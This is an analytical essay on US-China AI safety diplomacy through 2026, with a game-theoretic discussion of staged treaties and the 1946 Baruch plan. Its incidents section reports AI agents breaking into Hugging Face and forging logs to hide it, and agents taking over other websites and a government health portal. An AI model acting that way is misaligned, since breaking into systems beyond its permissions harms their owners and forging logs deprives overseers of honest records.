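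The underlying problem is what the Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap: officials who understand advanced models have little power, and those with power cannot evaluate the models. In Washington, CAISI has the expertise, but the security agencies have the authority. Beijing divides authority among at least half a dozen ministries and agencies. China's closest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutes that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. Before the two governments could compare test results, they would have to decide who on the Chinese side should receive them.

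The contrast with CAISI, the American safety institute, supports this explanation. CAISI came out of the same period of alarm and faced the same new president, but it had technical staff and companies that wanted to work with it, and it survived. The explanation cannot be complete, though, because the Biden administration stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without holding another round, so the channel had stalled before the transition. A new president who was discarding his predecessor's AI policy might also have closed even a well-staffed channel. The Asia Society describes mistrust and competition as fundamental and does not claim that bureaucracy explains everything.

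The other product of 2024 was a one-sentence statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the sentence in their accounts of the meeting, and neither has publicly withdrawn it. In 2026, the Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement does not define human control or provide any means of verification. It also requires very little of either government, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

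### The incidents of 2026

The second period of alarm came from actual break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, also described an earlier case in which OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

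Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories signed a letter calling for "pacing the frontier", and Dario Amodei's essay followed in September. China's internet regulator publicly warned of extreme risks from a loss of control over AI. American and Chinese politicians therefore had reasons to act that did not depend on anyone's forecast.

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents do not account for everything that followed. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the Asia Society found no matching statement from Washington. The incidents probably added the idea of an alert system. By early September, Chen reported, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They had also suggested that laboratories in both countries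 police themselves and share information to prevent such attacks.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two sides first discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the trade negotiations, led for the United States. The Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not usually had a large role in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate many agencies that want to take part.

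The US and Chinese governments each published an account of the summit on 25 and 26 September. The accounts are nearly the same in substance, and both announce a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The AI dialogue is the seventh of the eight items on that list.

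Neither text defines "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out the omission in the White House fact sheet, and Berkowitz found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By comparison, states adopted a convention on early notification within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, in addition to exchanging testing practices. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reported. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

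Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to run such a channel, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably on technical staff to handle the reports. If agents from Arden broke into a hospital in Belmont, Arden's government could not warn anyone until the company running the agents reported the break-in. The American arrangements for advanced models rely on voluntary cooperation, so requiring American companies to report incidents is itself a political fight.

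Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent presented an understanding on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. The Straits Times reported that he described it in at least two ways. In one version, humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would cover a drone choosing a target in the middle of a battle if a person had ordered the operation.

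VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so there is no text to settle the difference. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi only in general terms, saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. If the agreement is real, it extends the Lima sentence from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, and would be a rare case of one AI commitment building on another. But it is weaker in form than the Lima commitment, which both governments put in writing.

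It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions one, and no terms for the incident channel appear to have become public by 4 December. The two governments could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, because the September texts set no agenda or rank for the participants.

The military track produced a clearer result. At the September summit, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon announced the meeting but gave no details of any agreement.

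In the United States, political pressure also produced a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the first deadlines are 31 December, by which the companies are to hire outside auditors, and the end of January, by which they are to have minimum standards for internal controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. A company that misses a deadline breaks only a voluntary promise, although the schedule resembles a set of automatic steps on paper.

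### Resistance to limits in Washington and Beijing

Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, although he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had welcomed the September dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That warning comes close to rejecting in advance the later steps of every plan that begins with talks and ends with limits. Some American politicians do want limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but her party does not control the White House.

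Chinese officials sound more welcoming. They repeatedly told their American counterparts that the AI talks mattered, and wanted them to be a major result of the September summit. But a blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits apply equally to Chinese and American models, and China prefers to deal with AI through the United Nations and bodies it leads. In September, within a month of agreeing with the United States to discuss the dangers of AI, China also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-sponsored text that discourages AI-specific rules.

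Mistrust makes even technical exchanges awkward. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, which in Washington can sound like a request for American technology. The Asia Society adds that the US government's close work with leading American laboratories makes testing possible but can also persuade Beijing that those laboratories are now part of the American security state.

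Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can accommodate. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that position, the United States has little desire to slow down, and China has little desire to freeze the gap.

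McGuire's argument explains why there are no limits better than it explains why the incident channel is empty. Defining an incident or appointing a duty officer would barely weaken either side's position in the race. Some of the delay is more likely due to governments not having decided who is in charge. Reporting an incident is riskier, however, because it may reveal what a model can do or how it escaped. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

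A dispute over another issue can also close a communication channel. Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The hotline stayed closed for fifteen months, while a crisis over Taiwan was a real possibility. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

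The AI dialogue is vulnerable in the same way, because it grew out of trade talks and the trade truce faces a deadline in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures against November's chip restrictions.

Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both benefit. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings too in August 2022 and resumed them in 2024, so the record is only partly encouraging. The new incident channel has a narrow subject and could be useful to both countries, but the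 dialogue around it covers all the risks and benefits of AI. The dialogue's only scheduled date has passed without a public report of a meeting.

### The state of each commitment in December 2026

The table classifies each commitment by its outcome so far. The entries for 2026 are provisional.

| Commitment | State in early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summits that began at Bletchley, 2023 | Still meeting, with less about safety | Survived without deepening |
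| Safety institutes and their network, 2023–24 | At work under new names, without binding powers | Survived without deepening |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | Ended |
| Seoul commitments by companies, 2024 | In place, but each company sets its own line | Survived, partly on paper |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | No second round | Ended |
| Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Neither side has withdrawn it | Survived without deepening |
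| Beijing agreement to start talks, May 2026 | Led to the September talks and a promised channel | Deepened slightly |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No confirmed November round, no public terms | On paper so far |
| White House accord with companies, September 2026 | First dates fall on 31 December | Too early to classify |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No agreed text | Too early to classify |

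The commitments of 2023 and 2024 that survived either required very little or gave people work to do. By contrast, Anthropic's promise would have placed a heavy burden on the company if it had ever applied, and the Geneva talks had no specialist staff and no second meeting scheduled. With so few cases, this is only a pattern to look for elsewhere. The record also contains no binding limit that governments accepted under pressure and then had to follow, the kind of case that matters most to the proposals for staged agreements.

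Two or three years is a short time in which to judge what political pressure on AI has produced. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature nearly six years after the Cuban missile crisis. Three years after the crisis, it had led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The ozone convention of 1985 moved faster, leading to the Montreal Protocol in two and a half years, and more time than that has already passed since the Bletchley declaration.

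## Why would rivals agree in steps rather than all at once?

The AI plans that begin with talks and end with limits assume that easy steps make hard ones more likely. The record on AI is still too short to test that assumption. Economists and political scientists have studied the idea for more than sixty years, mostly with games, which are simplified models where each player's result depends on what the others do. They have found good reasons for moving in steps, but those reasons lead to different advice about which step should come first.

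### Small bets on a rival's good faith

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines two people who each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does the same. Once one has paid, the other is tempted to keep their own money. Both can foresee this, so neither pays. Schelling's remedy is to split the gifts into many small contributions, so that each person can test whether the other will pay without ever risking more than one contribution.

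Small deals also let rivals practice trusting each other. Two governments that would not trust each other on a large matter may do so on a minor one, and each learns from a few kept promises that the other values trust. Successful deals make the next one safer to propose, because the proposal no longer looks desperate. Schelling advises rivals to keep some minor disputes available for negotiation, since talks may never start if only the largest question is left.

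He applies the same reasoning to penalties. If a donor threatens to cut off all aid over a small misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, because the cut would hurt both sides. A small cut for each small misuse is more credible. Similarly, Belmont might doubt that Arden would restore the whole chip ban over one late declaration, but it would probably believe that Arden would hold back one shipment. However, cheats can also take small steps. If the only penalty in the treaty is a large one, Belmont can hide one modest training run and then another without ever giving Arden a good enough reason to impose it.

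Schelling argues from examples rather than a formal proof. His argument is weakest at the last step, because whoever makes the final contribution has nothing more to gain from being trusted. Dividing the total into smaller contributions reduces the temptation to withhold the last one but does not remove it.

### When complying pays

An example shows how much the end matters. Suppose each step of the treaty is worth 10 each to Arden and Belmont if both comply. If only one cheats, it gets 15 and the other loses 5. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Any cheating ends the process.

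In a treaty with exactly three steps, neither side has any later cooperation to protect at step three, so each does better by cheating whatever the other does. It gets 15 instead of 10 if the other complies, and zero instead of a loss of 5 if the other cheats. Both governments know this at step two. Complying then cannot secure cooperation at step three, so they cheat at step two as well, and by the same reasoning at step one. Economists call this backward induction. Each side ends up with zero, although it would have received 30 if both had complied at every step.

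Now suppose that nobody knows which step will be the last. After each step, the process continues to another with probability *d*. A side that complies can expect later steps to be worth

10*d* + 10*d*² + 10*d*³ + … = 10*d* / (1 − *d*).

Cheating brings an extra 5 now but loses all of that. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if 10*d* / (1 − *d*) is at least 5, which requires *d* to be at least one third.

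Right after the crisis, with voters frightened and both leaders invested in the treaty, *d* might be 0.9. The table shows what happens as the alarm fades.

| Chance of another step (*d*) | Expected value of later steps | Extra gain from cheating now | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 23.3 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5 | No |

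Only the expected future changes from row to row; the benefit of each step and the temptation to cheat stay the same. An inspector who checked only whether the parties were keeping the treaty would see no warning before it failed. Both sides comply fully at 0.4, when the value of the future has already fallen by more than nine-tenths, and both cheat at 0.3.

Each row assumes that both governments expect *d* to stay where it is. If they know from the start that it will drop to 0.3 at step five and stay there, step five works like a known last step, and the treaty unravels from there back to the beginning, even though *d* is 0.9 today. An uncertain date does much less harm. Suppose that before each new step there is a one in five chance that the pressure will pass and both sides will stop complying. If the chance of continuing is otherwise still 0.9, *d* becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and later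 steps are worth about 26. So Arden and Belmont can cooperate for a while even if they know the pressure will pass, as long as they don't know when. A fixed expiry date, such as Finke's five-year limit, removes that uncertainty unless members think an extension is likely.

A high *d* does not guarantee cooperation either. If Arden expects Belmont to cheat, Arden should cheat too, however valuable continued cooperation would have been. Each side needs a reason to keep the treaty and some confidence that the other sees the same reason. Schelling's practice deals are meant to build that confidence.

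James Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models states that first bargain over the terms of a deal and then live under it in a repeated game much like the one above. A longer future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms worth more, so states have a reason to bargain harder and put off signing. Steps may ease this problem, because an early step settles less of the final division, but they won't help much if governments expect the terms of the first step to become the starting point for all the others.

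### A benefit that arrives only at the end

Some treaties have a natural last step that both sides can foresee. A lasting benefit from completing the treaty can still prevent unravelling. Suppose Arden and Belmont each receive an extra amount *B* once both have complied with the final step. Complying at that step is now worth 10 + *B*, against 15 for cheating, so complying is at least as good as cheating if *B* is at least 5. Cheating at the step before would then put those later gains at risk, which gives both sides a reason to comply there too, and the same applies to the step before that.

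If the process may break off before the end, the final benefit has less influence on a government that has more steps left. When *d* is 0.9, a final benefit of 5 is enough at every step. When *d* is 0.3, the benefit has to be much larger to influence a government that still has several steps to go.

| Steps remaining after the present one | Smallest final benefit that makes complying pay (*d* = 0.3) |
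|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| One | 6.7 |
| Two | 12.2 |
| Three | 30.7 |

A government that doubts the treaty will survive needs either a very large reward or an early one. Spreading the same obligations over more steps makes each step less risky but delays the reward.

Marx and Matthews (2000) studied a general version of this problem in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*. Several people can contribute any amount to a shared project at any time before a deadline, and they see only the running total. Marx and Matthews proved that there are equilibria (sets of plans from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which the contributors essentially finish the project, provided that the deadline is distant, their preferences are similar, and they are patient or can contribute at short intervals. The same game can also have equilibria in which people contribute little, so the proof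 shows only that this outcome is possible.

Contributing little by little can produce more than contributing all at once, but when the number of rounds is known, this happens only if finishing brings a jump in benefits. Lockwood and Thomas (2002) explain in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* that without the jump, nobody gives in the final round, so nobody gives in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as with the three-step treaty.

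Who receives the final benefit, and for what, matters as much as its size. Marx and Matthews make the final benefit depend on the total contributed, so whoever makes the last contribution benefits from making it. Lockwood and Thomas construct a case in which each side's final benefit depends only on the other side finishing, so neither finishes, however patient they are. Their average payoff approaches 0.5, although each would have received 1.5 if both had finished.

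An AI treaty could easily have the second structure. If Arden would be safe once Belmont had capped its training, whatever Arden did, then Arden would lose something by taking its own final step and gain nothing. The chips would give Belmont more incentive if at least some arrived when the ceiling took effect instead of at signing. But Belmont might then refuse to wait, and disputes over who moves first can be enough to make a deal fail.

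### Steps that nobody can take back

So far, the punishment for cheating has been to end all cooperation, but that is not always possible. If Arden has dismantled a data centre and Belmont then breaks its word, Arden cannot immediately rebuild the centre. Lockwood and Thomas ask what rivals can achieve when no step can be reversed.

In one model, two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period, which can rise or stay the same but never fall. Cooperating more makes a player worse off and the other better off. Irreversibility helps because neither player can withdraw what it has already given. But it also means that if one player stops increasing its cooperation, the other can punish it only by stopping as well.

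The players therefore cannot go straight to full cooperation. If both were supposed to cooperate fully in the first period, a player who held back would enjoy the other's full cooperation for ever, and the other would have no further increase to withhold. The players must always leave room to cooperate more later. Lockwood and Thomas prove that in any equilibrium with some cooperation where both sides move at the same time, cooperation keeps rising without ever reaching its limit.

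In one of their examples, a player's payoff in each period is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The two would do best together at a level of 1, where each gets 0.5 per period. If players value each period at 0.8 times the one before, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.8 but never passes it. Stopping short of 1 loses them little, because each already gets 0.48 at 0.8. Cooperation stalls there because raising both levels further adds almost nothing to either player's payoff, while each can still save a meaningful amount by holding back.

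Here 0.8 takes the place of *d* above, and lowering it lowers the limit on cooperation. At 0.5, cooperation in this example can never exceed 0.5. The effect is harsher when costs and benefits rise in a straight line. Suppose each unit of cooperation costs the giver 1 and brings the other player 2. The players can then get as close as they like to full cooperation if the next period counts for more than half as much as the present one, but otherwise they cannot cooperate at all.

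The treaty of 10s and 15s collapses when the pressure goes, but an agreement built from irreversible steps would survive. If the players stopped valuing the future halfway along the path, they would keep the cooperation they had already achieved but add no more. A government that expects its window of pressure to close therefore has a reason to take irreversible steps early, especially since the first steps are the largest. In the example, the first step is 0.4, half of all the cooperation the players will ever achieve, and each later step is smaller.

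Lockwood and Thomas mention applications to disarmament, where complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed, and to the conversion of cars to unleaded petrol. The closest equivalent in an AI agreement would be destroying chips, although a country with its own chip factories could replace them. A promise not to start a large training run is at the other extreme, because a government can break it at any time.

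But irreversibility also limits cooperation. When Lockwood and Thomas let players take back a small part of their concessions, the players could sustain more cooperation, because each could punish the other by withdrawing past concessions as well as by refusing new ones. If the players are patient enough, even slight reversibility lets them cooperate fully from the start. This supports including a snapback in an agreement. But a snapback works best while both sides care about the future, so it is a poor substitute for irreversible steps once they no longer do.

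Trade agreements show that agreeing in steps can make sense even when governments can reverse every step, as they can with tariff cuts. In the model of Chisik (1998), firms respond to the first tariff cuts by specialising and by investing in capacity useful only for trade with the partner. Breaking the agreement would waste those investments, so the countries can now hold each other to lower tariffs than they could at the start. Early steps in an AI treaty could make a country lose either more or less from a later breach. Companies might build their business around inspected data centres and lobby to keep the treaty, or Belmont might use the open chip market to stockpile chips and then lose less from a breach.

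### Learning whom you are dealing with

In all the models so far, each side knows what the other wants. In practice, Arden may not know whether Belmont's government wants a lasting arrangement or only a temporary pause. Joel Watson, an economist, treats small steps as a way to find out.

Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship and separately choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each partner is either good, meaning lasting cooperation is possible with a partner of the same kind, or bad, meaning it will betray sooner or later. Neither knows the other's type. Watson shows that under their best plans, the partners generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Bad partners reveal themselves quickly, when betrayal still does little damage, and two good partners can build lasting cooperation however pessimistic they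 were at the start.

Raising the stakes too fast makes the test unreliable. Suppose that betrayal would bring Belmont's government 150 instead of 15, and that *d* is 0.9. Complying forever, counting the present step, is worth only 100 to it, so it intends to cheat at some point. If all steps have equal stakes, it cheats at once, because complying now and cheating at the next step would be worth only 10 + 0.9 × 150 = 145. If the stakes grow by a tenth with each step, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 165 = 158.5, so Belmont complies for now and Arden mistakes this for good faith.

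Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, analyse this trade-off when one side sets the stakes and only the other side's intentions are hidden. Although they let the first side change its plan as it learns, they still find that the relationship starts small and grows gradually to its maximum, and that cooperation is possible whatever the first side initially believes about how common bad partners are. They assume, however, that some partners are good. If none were, starting slowly would limit the damage but would not lead to cooperation.

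By this reasoning, a sequence of easy steps followed by one very demanding step is badly designed. The path that Scher and colleagues sketch, with its halt in stage four, is close to this. A government that planned to train models in secret during the halt would have every reason to declare its data centres honestly in stages one to three. Its good record would be some evidence of its competence and would help inspectors know where to look, but it would be weak evidence that the government meant to stop.

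The partners in Watson's model also keep the same character throughout. But a government can lose an election, and Arden's reasons for trusting one Belmont cabinet may not apply to the next. The slower the sequence, the more likely Arden will be dealing with different people by the time the stakes are high.

The two models give conflicting advice. Lockwood and Thomas's players take their largest step first, while Watson's start with their smallest. The models differ because Lockwood and Thomas assume that players have no doubts about each other, while Watson assumes that they can end the relationship after a betrayal. Rivals who fear each other's intentions and also expect the pressure to fade face both problems. They could reduce the conflict by choosing early steps that are hard to undo but would do little harm if the other side cheated, such as telling each other where their large chip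 clusters are.

### What happens when people play these games

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. Several of the best known use a weakest-link game, in which a group does only as well as its least cooperative member. No player gains by holding back when everyone else is cooperating fully, so the only reason to hold back is fear that someone else will.

Large groups usually struggle to cooperate because one nervous player can lead everyone else to cooperate less. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber started with pairs, who find cooperation easier, and slowly added players until the groups had twelve members. The newcomers knew how the group had played before they joined. Some of these groups still cooperated at a high level with twelve members, while groups that began large did not. The treaty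 equivalent would be a small group of founding members that admits others once it has a record of cooperation to show them.

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) kept the groups fixed and changed the stakes. In each round, players chose whether to contribute a required amount to a project that succeeded only if everybody contributed. The researchers randomly assigned players to a required amount that was high from the first round, one that started low and then jumped, or one that rose gradually to the same high level. Once the stakes were high, the groups with gradual increases did better than both of the others. That result fits Watson's warning about raising stakes too fast, though probably for a different reason, since players had nothing to gain by waiting for higher stakes to betray the others. A sudden jump may have made them less sure that everyone would contribute.

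People giving to charity are tempted to hold back, because each would prefer the others to pay. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) used charitable giving to test the ideas of Schelling and of Marx and Matthews. They compared games with one round of contributions to games with several, and varied whether completing the project brought a jump in benefits and whether players could respond to what others in their group had given. People contributed more when they could give in instalments, as Schelling had suggested, but the increase did not seem to depend on the jump or on whether players could respond to one another.

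Both findings are hard to reconcile with the theory, under which instalments should not have helped at all when there was a known last round and no jump. If instalments help even when players cannot react to each other, the reason can hardly be that each is testing the other's good faith. Perhaps people just give more often when they have several chances to give. If so, the result gives treaty negotiators little reason for optimism, because a government will not restrain its AI industry more often just because it has three chances to do so.

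Other experiments leave more room for trust. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, let players make small commitments to a common fund and found evidence that this can raise contributions. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Starting Small*, had pairs play a prisoners' dilemma exactly twice. In this game, as in each step of Arden and Belmont's treaty, cheating pays more whatever the other player does. Players who could divide the stakes between the two rounds chose to start small and so cooperated more. Backward induction implies that purely selfish players should cheat in both rounds. Andreoni and colleagues assume instead that some people will do the right thing if they think their partner is likely enough to do so. They add that the stakes should be larger in the second round, but not too much larger.

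Hua and Watson also describe an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which the partnership had no fixed end and players knew little about each other's incentives. Players who could start with low stakes and raise them gradually did so, and they built trust.

In the experiments, researchers can randomly assign similar groups to play the same game with only the order of the steps changed, so a difference in behaviour is likely to come from the order. Diplomatic historians can't make this comparison, because nobody can rerun an event like the Cuban missile crisis with a different treaty.

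The experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be between states. The players are typically students who stand to win or lose small sums over an hour or two. Each decides alone, while a government answers to ministries, companies and voters who may disagree. The experimenter also guarantees that the rules will not change and pays everyone according to them, and no authority does this for the United States and China. Players who cooperate on principle may account for much of the cooperation in a two-round game, and it is unclear whether a state has any equivalent, particularly after a change of leader.

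The weakest-link results are the hardest to apply to AI agreements, because they assume a government that would keep to a ceiling if it were sure its rival would too. If Belmont would train in secret even with Arden fully compliant, raising the stakes gradually would not by itself change its mind. Some AI researchers think superintelligence is so dangerous that cheating would be self-destructive. Governments that believed this would be in something like the weakest-link game, but an alarmed government may believe it in the month after an accident and doubt it two years later. None of these experiments tested what happens when players' reasons for cooperating weaken partway through the game.

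## Who has to give something up first?

In most of the games above, a step hurts the player who takes it and helps the other, but it doesn't change how either would fare if cooperation broke down. Real concessions often do. If Arden explains to Belmont how its best models work, Belmont can still use that knowledge after the treaty collapses. This can stop two governments from signing an agreement that both would prefer to none, and it gives them a reason to fight over the order of the steps.

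### When a concession makes the other side stronger

The political scientists James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One answer is the commitment problem. If power is likely to shift after a settlement, the side that expects to weaken cannot trust the terms to last, and may prefer to fight while it is still strong. Sometimes a concession itself causes the shift. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad. The islands were worth little, but giving them up could have left Finland weaker against the next demand, and the two countries went to war.

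The same reasoning applies to a technology race. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to Arden and Belmont together. A race wastes 20 of that and leaves Arden with 60 and Belmont with 20, so both would do better with an agreed split of 70 and 30. But Belmont won't sign unless it can check that Arden is complying, and checking teaches Belmont so much about Arden's methods that a later race would leave Arden with 30 and Belmont with 50.

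So from the second year on, Belmont will refuse any split that gives it less than 50. Even if Belmont let Arden have the whole 100 in the first year, the deal would bring Arden at most 100 + 9 × 50 = 550 over ten years. Racing would bring it 600, so Arden refuses. The two keep racing and end up with 600 and 200, although the original split would have given them 700 and 300.

Powell's condition for a breakdown is roughly that power shifts by more than the two sides save by avoiding the conflict. Here Belmont's position in a race improves by 30, while the deal saves only 20 a year. If inspection had improved Belmont's position by only 10, Belmont would have had no reason to reject the 70–30 split later. The deal could also survive if Belmont gave up something comparable at the same time, or if Arden could take back what it had given.

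### Which concessions can a government take back?

A government can end a freeze on training or restore suspended sanctions, but it cannot take back a secret it has revealed. Destroying weapons or chips falls between these cases, because a country may be able to replace them.

However, returning to an earlier policy does not always restore the earlier balance of power. Arden can end a one-year freeze in a day, but that will not restore its lead if Belmont has spent the year catching up. Arden can also stop selling chips, but that would not recover the ones it has already delivered. A negotiator therefore has to ask what the other side would keep if the agreement ended the next day. American and Soviet diplomats faced that question in 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs.

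### The American plan of 1946

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, drew up a staged plan in November 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how governments would first share basic science, then accept inspections while gradually exchanging more sensitive information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The following month, the Soviet Union agreed that a new UN Atomic Energy Commission should work in stages. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, attributes this mainly to the West agreeing to tie the commission closely to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

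In March 1946, five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs, while nations ran only the safer facilities. The consultants did not believe inspectors could police dangerous plants run by nations. They wanted the Authority's plants spread among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm the others without gaining a monopoly.

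The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, but Bush, the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, pressed them to. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so the Soviets would be the stronger side if the Americans gave up the bomb in one step. Wu writes that the consultants worried a schedule would signal distrust, but feared that somebody else would write it if they refused.

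As published, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the first step in the sequence, which was for the Authority to get control of raw materials, because everything else depended on it. Governments would negotiate the timing of the United States' handover of its plants, stockpiles and bombs. The consultants thought this order "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the plan but would not affect whether it worked. That distinction is hard to maintain, since a control system does not work if a great power refuses to join.

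The consultants also treated knowledge separately from physical facilities. Moving plants takes years, so negotiators can schedule it, but knowledge cannot be taken back once it is shared. The United States would therefore release some secrets for the negotiations, more when the Authority began work, and those about weapons perhaps much later. The consultants thought the theoretical secrets might bring a rival's bomb forward by a year or so, or might make no significant difference. The American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, and if the plan collapsed, the United States would still be ahead.

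This reassured Americans, but it gave Moscow a reason to object. Dean Acheson, who led the committee that oversaw the consultants, added in a covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, only at some later stage, which he did not specify.

### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority but demanded swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal, had opposed adding punishments because they saw the plan as a warning system and thought absolute security was impossible. Critics at the time thought the veto hardly mattered, since the only real sanction against a great power would be war, and other states could go to war whatever the Security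 Council decided. But Baruch had stressed the veto issue so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise.

Baruch said explicitly that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its production secrets only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. The Authority, meanwhile, would survey all the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

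Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union held two cards: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The plan asked it to show both cards at once, after which the United States would decide whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could leave partway through, having given up little and learned a great deal that Moscow could not make secret again. The Americans could also have used a map of Soviet mines and laboratories to choose targets, at a time when several of their generals favoured a preventive attack.

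The American sequence also required someone to declare each stage complete. The majority on the UN commission wanted the commission to decide, which would have made every stage conditional on its judgment. The Soviet Union had few allies on the commission, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international controlling body to be American in practice.

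### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, recorded that under his plan governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. A system of control would come afterwards, and the Security Council veto would stay. Wu notes that the Soviets themselves recognised that nothing guaranteed the second agreement, on control.

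| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Survey of uranium, then a working control system with punishments | Ban on atomic weapons and destruction of all stocks |
| Later steps | End of American bomb-making and disposal of the bombs | Agreement on international control |
| Position if the process stops halfway | The United States has its bombs and knows where the Soviet mines are | The United States has no bombs and cannot check what the Soviet Union is building |

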